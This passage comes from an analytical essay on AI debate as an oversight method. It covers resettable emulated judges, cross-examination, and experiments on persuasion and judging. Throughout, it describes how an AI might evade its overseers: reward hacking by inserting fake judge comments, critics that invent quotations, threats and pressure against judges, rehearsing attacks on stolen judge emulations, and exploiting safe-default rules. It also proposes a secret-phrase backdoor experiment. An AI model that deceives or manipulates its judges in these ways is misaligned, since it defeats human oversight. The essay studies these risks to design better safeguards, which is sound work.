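The operators must still decide who should win. Since full copies can go on listening, the operators no longer have to give Alice 25% for making the accusation. They could score the debate by the full copies alone, but then a successful attacker wins. They could declare a draw whenever the reply changes many verdicts, but a losing debater would try to force a draw with a frightening false accusation. Someone in the online discussion suggested weighting debates towards the safer option for decisions such as whether to release an AI. A court could apply this by approving the grid software only if both the stopped and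 the full copies approve. This would give Alice close to a veto, which is tolerable when refusing is safe, but not when the old software is about to fail.

### Giving each sub-claim a fresh judge

Resets could also change how a debate divides up a question. In late 2019, researchers at OpenAI ran debates between people about tricky physics problems, with one side defending a wrong answer. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on each debate. The dishonest debater dodged questions, changed the subject and kept repeating the most appealing part of the argument.

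They therefore gave debates a stricter structure. Each debater supports a position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and objects to parts of the opponent's argument. The opponent concedes or challenges each objection. The next round is about one of the challenged objections, and the process repeats. Whoever wins the last and narrowest disagreement wins the whole debate.

A fresh copy of an emulated judge could rule on that last disagreement without seeing the earlier rounds. It would have none of the trust, fear or confusion that a debater had built up in other copies, and an attack would have to fit into a few hundred characters. Irving and colleagues had already imagined a judge who can follow only three statements at a time out of a hundred. In theory, such a judge can still decide any problem in PSPACE, just as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking each move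 against the rules and counting the final score. They worried that real people might be worse at judging this way.

A narrow view also removes context. Barnes and colleagues found that judges sometimes needed text from earlier rounds to understand the claims in the last one. Even a claim that is clear by itself can mislead. Suppose ten trials of the grid software came out well, but all used the same faulty simulator. A copy that rules on one trial can't see that the other nine add almost no evidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives this problem as a general reason why debate may fail on hard questions, since debate has no good method for combining correlated evidence.

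A debater can also steer the argument towards the judge's mistakes. To be cautious, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest side choose which objection to pursue. Suppose a judge would get 1% of sub-claims wrong, and the dishonest debater can steer the debate to any of 300 independent ones. The judge then has a 95% chance of being wrong about at least one, and a debater who knows the judge well will choose it. Using a fresh copy of the judge doesn't help if every copy makes that mistake.

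Irving addresses this problem in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). He considers a branching argument too large to check in full, where people answer questions at the tips of the branches, and looks for changes to the debate that would partly protect it from their systematic errors. Such errors are also a weak point in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how developers might argue that an AI trained with debate is safe to use.

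Copies also make it easy to swap the speaking order. Irving and colleagues suggested running two debates with the AIs trading places, but a single human judge would then have to take in twice as much. With resets, some copies hear Alice first and others hear Bob first, and a large difference between the two groups is one of the signs of manipulation discussed earlier. Irving and colleagues also wanted to ask the judge's opinion at several points, because if a debate is working, the judge's opinion should settle by the end. Separate copies could answer at each point, so that no copy feels bound by an earlier answer.

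### Rewinding the debater

Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters could exploit ambiguity in strict debates. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. The displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but that doesn't make the water spill, and it doesn't increase if the term includes the trapped air. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the part under attack, and the honest one had too little space to explain the switch.

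Their remedy was cross-examination, which rewinds a debater instead of the judge. A debater writes a short question about something the opponent said earlier. A copy of the opponent, started from the moment just after that statement, answers without knowing how the debate has gone since. The questioner can ask roughly ten times and show the judge any one of the answers. A dishonest debater must either settle on one meaning of "the iceberg" from the start, which exposes the false step, or risk giving contradictory answers.

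Nobody can rewind a human debater, but a proposed approximation uses teams of two. One partner leaves the room and comes back having seen only the earlier part of the debate. Both partners then answer the same question, and the other team wins if it can tell which answer came from the partner who had been away.

In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class of questions whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check. It is also far easier to arrange than a resettable judge, because the debaters are already software and nobody has to emulate a brain or end copies of a person. However, it finds only contradictions in what a debater says, so an AI could answer every question consistently and still frighten the judge into approving the software. A court would therefore probably want to reset both the debaters and the judge.

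Cross-examination also works poorly when an argument is too large for either side to check. The honest debater may know that a flaw exists but be unable to find it, and the rules let an argument stand if no one exposes a flaw in it. Rewinding the judge wouldn't help, since a fresh copy can't find the flaw either. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) addresses this problem by dividing the question differently.

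### Debate with a single AI

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed getting the benefits of debate without a second AI. In Kosoy's earlier scheme, an AI learns what a person values by giving them advice and treating a permanent change in their behaviour as a sign that the advice was useful. To limit manipulation, the AI may give only advice that a human could have given. Kosoy thought this restriction was too weak, because the AI could still give every argument for a position and none against it.

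The new version builds into the AI the assumption that a person decides almost perfectly after hearing a debate in which at least one side gives the best possible advice. The AI can then work out what the person would do after such a debate without holding one. It would choose a different course only if that course were even better by the same assumption.

This would spare the judge from hearing a hostile speaker, and no one could make a false accusation. But there would also be no opponent to object if the assumption were wrong. A resettable judge could help test the assumption beforehand, in staged debates with known answers and one honest side. However, resets would erase the permanent changes that the AI is supposed to learn from, so the operators would have to leave some copies running for weeks.

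### Experiments with people and language models

The study by Carro and colleagues, which questioned people before and after an AI debate, had 507 participants. In each debate, one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, each for three turns of at most 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among people who instead questioned a single AI advocate, which might be defending either statement, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance.

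This is some evidence that an opponent protects a human judge, though the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and so had more room to improve. It ended only modestly above 50%. More confident judgements were right more often. In a larger sample that included people who later discussed the case in groups, 61.3% of all judgements after a debate were right, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only about a quarter of judgements were that confident.

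Language models weaker than the debaters gained less. Without instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may have been chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and these models probably knew many of the facts already.

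Earlier studies fit this explanation. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters could read a story that the judges couldn't see. Carro and colleagues note that debate helped weaker models in that study, and that human judges did better than models in every format. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used debate to score a stronger model's answers. According to Carro and colleagues, it found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

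The success of human judges may not last. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, reanalysed earlier work that seemed to support simple oversight methods. It concluded that the human judges had probably benefited from knowing things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. An emulated judge would have a person's knowledge, but by the time anyone can build one, the AIs may know everything that person knows.

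Each participant in Carro and colleagues' experiment judged only one exchange, much like a fresh copy hearing its first debate. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if an AI had already rehearsed on other copies of the same person. The debaters also argued assigned statements and weren't trained against these judges, so the results reflect ordinary debates rather than the worst a determined attacker could do.

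### Juries and copies

In the same study, combining people's judgements helped more than anything else. When small groups voted after reading a debate, their accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among participants did not improve accuracy further.

Different people make different mistakes, but copies of one judge share many of theirs, so a vote among copies would mostly cancel out only random variation. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy is right 90% of the time on seven cases in ten and 20% of the time on the other three. One copy is then right 69% of the time on average, and a majority vote of seven copies would be right in about 71% of cases. If seven people were each right 69% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 86% of the time.

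Carro and colleagues also tested panels in which every member was Claude Sonnet 4, with some members told to start from true beliefs and others from false ones. Using seven members instead of three made no reliable difference. When the panels had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of three that didn't need a consensus, 25.8% of members who were right but outnumbered gave up their answer, while 17.7% of those who were wrong and outnumbered corrected theirs. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-member panels that combined several models and gave members different personas.

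*AGI and Lock-in* suggested letting copies of a mind discuss their conclusions. These results suggest that a court should collect the copies' votes before any discussion and be wary of a unanimous verdict reached afterwards. The evidence is indirect, because the models were following instructions about what to believe, whereas copies of an emulated person would have just heard different things.

Even different language models often make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases where a specialised judging model had been confidently wrong. The median verdict of three language models matched that model's answer in 82 of them. Such strong agreement may also mean some reference answers were wrong.

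Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), discussed by Carro and colleagues, argue on theoretical grounds that a dishonest debater can win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and that a varied jury might prevent this. Their argument supports the earlier suggestion of using emulations of different people.

### Training debaters against a judge who never learns

The closest experiment so far to a resettable judge facing an AI that remembers comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used scores from a weaker model, the judge, to train a language model to solve mathematics problems. Reward hacking means earning high scores by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well. The judge stayed fixed, so it scored every solution from the same starting state, while the solver kept learning from the results.

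Without an opponent, the solver learned to manipulate the judge by inserting comments written to look as if they came from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Its scores rose while its accuracy fell. Averaging eight votes from the judge on each solution didn't prevent this. Resetting a judge therefore gives little protection when the AI can learn from every hearing, as in the earlier toy model where each attack was stronger than the last.

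The researchers then trained the same model to also play a critic that was rewarded more when the judge ruled against the solver. With the critic, the judge's rulings stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7% instead of collapsing. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when a program checked the answers directly, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's scoring and a perfect check.

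The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials with no word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably lead the players to manipulate the judge unless something restrains them. They limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which kept the game balanced but left less room to explain subtle errors. When they deliberately weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solver's work. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, though the solver also turned to capital letters and accusations.

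They also trained a critic with the correct answers and rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic improved slowly, although the same model readily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was its only task. This is a problem for any debate that relies on the truth being easier to defend, especially since mathematics should be a favourable case, because a judge can check each step.

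Neither Carro and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues trained debaters against human judges or tested a takeover accusation. Researchers could try the forked hearing on a language model now. They could train a judge to obey a secret phrase, give the phrase to one of the debaters in half the debates, and let the opponent make true and false accusations. They could then use the three groups of copies to measure how often operators can tell the phrase from a good reply. A similar experiment on people could use only much weaker forms of manipulation.

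## Attacks that succeed within one exposure

In a single-exposure attack, an AI wins a wrong verdict within one hearing. A reset can't help, because it restores the judge only after the judge has given that verdict. Shorter hearings don't solve the problem, because any hearing long enough for an honest explanation also gives the AI time to mislead.

The operators can still compare exposed copies of the judge with unexposed ones before anyone acts on the verdict. How much they learn depends on how the attack works.

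### Three kinds of attack

The most ordinary attack is a wrong argument that looks sound to this judge. It might contain a false figure that the judge can't check, or a mistake in a branch of engineering that the judge only half remembers. The judge stays calm and can explain its ruling clearly afterwards. Comparing copies would show that the argument changed the verdict, but an equally convincing correct argument would change it too. The tests for manipulation described earlier are also weak here, because the judge is reasoning normally from something false.

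Pressure and emotion can also work within one conversation. The AI might frighten the judge, shame it, or keep pressing until agreeing feels like a relief. It might also offer bribes or make threats, including threats against the emulated judge's living family. The comparison would again show a change, but this time the operators can investigate further by giving other copies the same facts without the pressure, or a quiet evening before they rule. Either should shrink the effect. A threat may be just as frightening the next morning, but anyone who reads the transcript would probably recognise it.

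The remaining kind of attack would be an input that overrides a person's judgement, as malformed data can take control of a badly written program. Nobody has shown that such an input exists for people. Flashing lights can cause seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, but they don't make anyone approve a particular plan. An override would probably stand out in a comparison, since nearly every exposed copy would give the same verdict. The operators could also play the material to fresh copies and then ask about something unrelated, such as repainting a bridge. An argument about grid software shouldn't affect the answer, but a crude override might. A more careful attacker would evade this test by designing the override to work only on the grid question.

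An emulation also runs on ordinary software, which has bugs. Input that exploited a bug could alter the judge without persuading it of anything. If the attack reached the saved state, it would alter the unexposed copies too, and comparing them with the exposed copy would not reveal the change. Only conventional computer security protects against this.

Strong attacks are the easiest to notice. If 20% of unexposed copies approve and every exposed copy does, the operators can detect the difference with a handful of copies. A cautious AI would wait for a case on which the judge is almost undecided. Suppose the court follows the majority of a very large number of exposed copies, and 49% of copies would approve without hearing the AI. The AI wins the case if it raises that share to 52%. By the earlier formula, the operators would need about 4,350 copies per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting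 the change.

### Why more copies may not help

The court might hope to outvote an attack. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of fooling each of 101 judges, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least 51 of them are fooled, which has the probability

P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(101 − k), for k from 51 to 101

If 101 judges each err 30% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about one case in 77,000. But if the judges are identical copies that always err together, the majority is wrong 30% of the time, the same as a single judge.

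Real copies would fall somewhere in between, because random variation would separate them a little. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the judges' errors are independent and 1 if they always err together. The share of wrong votes among *n* judges then varies as much as it would among a smaller number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | Effective number for 101 copies | Effective number for 10,001 copies |
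|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 10,001 |
| 0.01 | 50.5 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effective number of copies never exceeds 1/ρ, however many the court adds. An attacker can also do better than these figures by choosing arguments that the copies tend to get wrong together.

Judges emulated from different people would share fewer weaknesses. Suppose the AI has found an argument that always fools one member of a panel of seven and has an independent 20% chance of fooling each of the other six. The AI needs at least three of those six for a majority, and gets them about 10% of the time. If the chance for each is 50%, the AI wins 66% of the time, and at 80% it wins 98% of the time. The panel therefore helps only if arguments that fool one member often fail on the rest. An AI that could rehearse on all seven would look for an argument that fools at least four of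 them.

Saved states of one person from different days would require only one scan and one volunteer. They would help against errors that depend on mood, tiredness or recent reading. The operators could make the states differ more by training them separately, for instance by having one copy study control engineering for a year and another study fraud. Each new state would need its own tests, and all the states would probably share any blind spot the person has had since childhood.

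The operators could also reword the AI's material differently for each copy. This should work best against an attack that depends on exact words or timing, as an override might. It wouldn't stop a false figure that survives every rewording, and whoever rewords the material would be exposed to the original. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests letting some copies advise on how to inform the others. That would put people with the judge's own standards in charge of the editing, but the AI could then try to fool the advisers first.

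### How far one conversation moves people

The best evidence on single conversations comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute, Stanford and the London School of Economics. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The conversations meant to persuade typically lasted 14 minutes.

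| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI moved people by about 13 or 14 points on average. Of those who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. The debaters included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves, and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Even so, none of the 318 estimates for individual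 persuaders in the first two experiments reached the AI's average.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the coached debaters matched it, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The amount of information seems to explain most of the AI's lead. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which tested 19 models on 76,977 people, had already found that the number of checkable claims predicts persuasion. This is a correlation, and the restriction also changed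 speed and length. Still, when human persuaders relied on stories, shared values or careful listening, they did no better than when they relied on facts.

This makes wrong arguments that look sound the most pressing of the three attacks. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false (a correlation of 0.05). A judge who heard 37 claims in 15 minutes would have little time to check any of them.

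The effects had mostly worn off when the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. That is reassuring about elections held months after the persuasion, but a judge rules at the end of the hearing, when the effect is probably near its peak.

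Conversations with AI also change what people do with small amounts of money. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) measured how often people chose a sponsored book. Choosing at random among the five books would have given 20%. In two comparison conditions, 22% and 27% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61% in the main persuasion condition and 56% and 41% in two variants of it.

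These participants were paid volunteers who weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI, whereas a judge would know it was hearing an AI and would expect to be misled. That may help less than it seems, because earlier research cited in the study found that labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Expertise might help a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less, though a smaller lead doesn't necessarily mean more resistance to AI. The participants also didn't have to abandon a firm commitment or approve something dangerous.

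### Whether much stronger persuasion is possible

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think chance limits what anyone can achieve in some areas, including persuasion, and that trained people are already close to that limit. They also object that participants in persuasion experiments usually have little or nothing to lose by being persuaded. People often give to charity voluntarily, so getting a participant to donate a £20 bonus tells us little about whether an AI could get them to do something dangerous.

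*AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's wider view that AI is just a new tool that can be controlled without technical breakthroughs. The 2026 experiments don't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, because changing your mind about a policy isn't against your interests and donating up to £1 barely is. But the experiments weaken the reasoning behind that prediction. They argue that human slowness doesn't matter for most tasks, yet most of the AI's advantage in text conversations seems to come from speed and length.

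A study that Bocconi University reported in 2025 also supports the sceptics. Small language models already matched people at writing single persuasive messages, and larger models did little better, which suggested a ceiling. The newer experiments show that long conversations can persuade people more than single messages, but the models' lead over the best human persuaders was still only about four points. A commenter on the online essay *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that human minds may already be well adapted to persuasion, as they aren't to mathematics, because people have competed to persuade each other for a very long time. The commenter was unsure, given how well language models already argue.

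*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that AI persuasion may be much stronger. It argues that the real danger is an adviser people have every reason to trust, and that they are wrong to picture a salesman. In its example, a politician once ignored an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill and had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. When the AI later claims that a longtime aide is disloyal, the politician has good reason to listen. The AI need only highlight the evidence against the aide and leave out the rest. Anyone who distrusts such a capable adviser works more slowly than rivals who don't. According to the essay, an AI probably couldn't convince people that 1 + 1 = 3, but it could probably get most people to do something slightly crazy.

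Most of that influence builds up over months, through a record of good advice and colleagues who consult the same AI, so resets would remove much of it. Some would return if the operators praised the AI's past advice when briefing the judge, as they might have to do to be honest.

*Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI wouldn't need to persuade everyone. It could approach many people, support whichever made progress, and gain power through them, much as some dictators gained it through their followers. The essay also points to people who have wrecked their lives after becoming absorbed in chatbot conversations. This is weaker evidence about a judge, because the operators can choose someone who seems hard to sway. But a person who resists most approaches may still have one weakness. For example, if each of 20 styles of persuasion worked on an independently chosen random tenth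 of people, 88% of people would be susceptible to at least one. The figure would be lower if the same people tended to fall for every style.

The AI can exploit a weakness like this within one hearing only if it already knows about it. Finding such weaknesses in living people is slow. The four experiments described above took about seven months to collect fewer than 19,000 conversations. Another commenter on the essay pointed out that if you can simulate someone accurately, you can try many arguments on the simulation and keep the ones that work. An emulated judge is such a simulation, so anyone who stole its saved state could run a million 14-minute conversations in about ten days, using 1,000 copies at natural speed. This is the strongest reason to think an emulated judge might be easier to manipulate than the person it came from.

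Resets also undermine one of the sceptics' better arguments. A friend of the essay's author argues that people, unlike operating systems, notice strange events and adapt to new tricks. A reset judge can't adapt in this way, so the operators would have to adapt for it.

The evidence supports planning for an AI that is somewhat more persuasive than the best people, and even more persuasive if it has practised on the judge. We can still only guess whether any AI could get a prepared, well-chosen judge to approve an obviously harmful plan within an hour. A court that relied on the sceptics being right would have no other protection if they were wrong.

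### Holding the verdict back

The simplest response is to keep the verdict sealed until the operators have compared it with those of the unexposed and neutral copies. This might take a few hours if the copies run in parallel at natural speed, but at least five days at the speed of the Fudan simulation. If the old grid software had a 1% chance of failing each day, a five-day wait would carry a 4.9% risk of failure. An AI could also invent a deadline to make the operators skip the comparison, so the operators should decide how to handle emergencies before anyone reports one.

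Delay also gives the exposed copies time to calm down, which should help against fear and other passing emotions, but less against a wrong argument that looks sound. The opinions in the 2026 experiments faded only over months, and nothing suggests that false beliefs faded faster than true ones.

The operators could instead cap the length of the AI's case. In the 2026 experiments, the restricted AI wrote about 350 words per conversation, compared with about 1,900 for the unrestricted one, and replied more slowly. These restrictions reduced the effect by only about 30%, from roughly 14 points to 10. A cap therefore helps modestly, but it also limits honest explanations. The proof that two substations can bring down the grid might need 2,000 words, and a judge who hears only 350 would have to take the rest on trust. The operators could allow more words but release them slowly, so that the judge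 has time to think about each claim. The experiments restricted length and speed together, so they can't show how well that would work.

A court could also let the judge approve only actions that people can undo. The engineers might install the new software at one substation, with the old version ready to take over, and decide later whether to extend it to the whole grid. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend reversible actions and other safeguards from established engineering, such as circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and giving each system only the access it needs. These safeguards limit the damage from a wrong verdict, however the AI obtained it.

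The drawback is that someone still has to make the valuable decisions that can't be undone. If the court passes them to human officials, those officials may also need to hear the AI's case, and they can't be reset. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that when people must approve every AI decision, they tend either to approve without scrutiny or to lose out to less cautious competitors. Some actions that seem reversible may also be hard to undo. Installing the new software at even one substation might be, if that software controls the switches that would restore the old version. A long series of small reversible approvals could also leave the engineers dependent on the AI, even though no single judge had approved that.

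The strictest response is to choose a safe default whenever exposed copies disagree with unexposed ones. For the grid, that would normally mean keeping the old software. This would stop any attack that needs to change a refusal into an approval, provided the operators run enough copies to see the change. But an AI is most useful when it knows something the judge doesn't, which is also when it is most likely to change the judge's mind. The rule would therefore also block honest arguments such as the substation proof, which raised approval from 20% to 100%.

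Whether the rule is worth its cost depends on the stakes. Suppose a share *m* of the approvals that the hearing produced came from manipulation and would cause harm *H*, while the rest would bring benefit *B*. Refusing all of them is better than accepting all of them when

m × H > (1 − m) × B, or equivalently m > B / (B + H)

If a bad approval does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, refusing is better once more than 9% of the changed verdicts come from manipulation. If it does 100 times as much harm, the threshold is about 1%. For example, if 5 of 100 changed verdicts come from manipulation, accepting them all gives a net gain equal to the benefit of 45 good approvals at ten times the harm, but a net loss equal to the benefit of 405 at 100 times. Refusing by default therefore makes sense for a plan that could black out a country for months, and much less sense for a new maintenance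 schedule. However, the operators won't know what share of changed verdicts comes from manipulation, and can only estimate it from staged cases, where an AI might behave differently than in real ones.

*AGI and Lock-in* describes how an overly cautious institution might halt technological progress altogether to avoid questions its original values can't answer. That could leave it unable to move beyond Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. A single court wouldn't go that far, but one that rejected every surprising proposal would also give up some progress for the sake of caution.

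A rule with fewer drawbacks would treat disagreement as a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the AI's words. Engineers could test the substation claim by switching off both substations in a simulator that the AI had no part in building. If the simulated grid goes down, the court can approve the new software without deciding whether the judge was persuaded fairly. This takes time and money, and it works only for testable claims. Advice about what another government will do next year, or about which risks are worth taking, usually can't be tested this way.

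An AI could also exploit the safe default. If it wanted the old software to stay in place and fail, it could argue badly or frighteningly enough that exposed copies refused where unexposed copies would have approved. The rule would then keep the old software in place. The operators would need a default that is tolerable whichever outcome the AI wants, such as running the old software at reduced load while engineers investigate, but in some cases no such default will exist.
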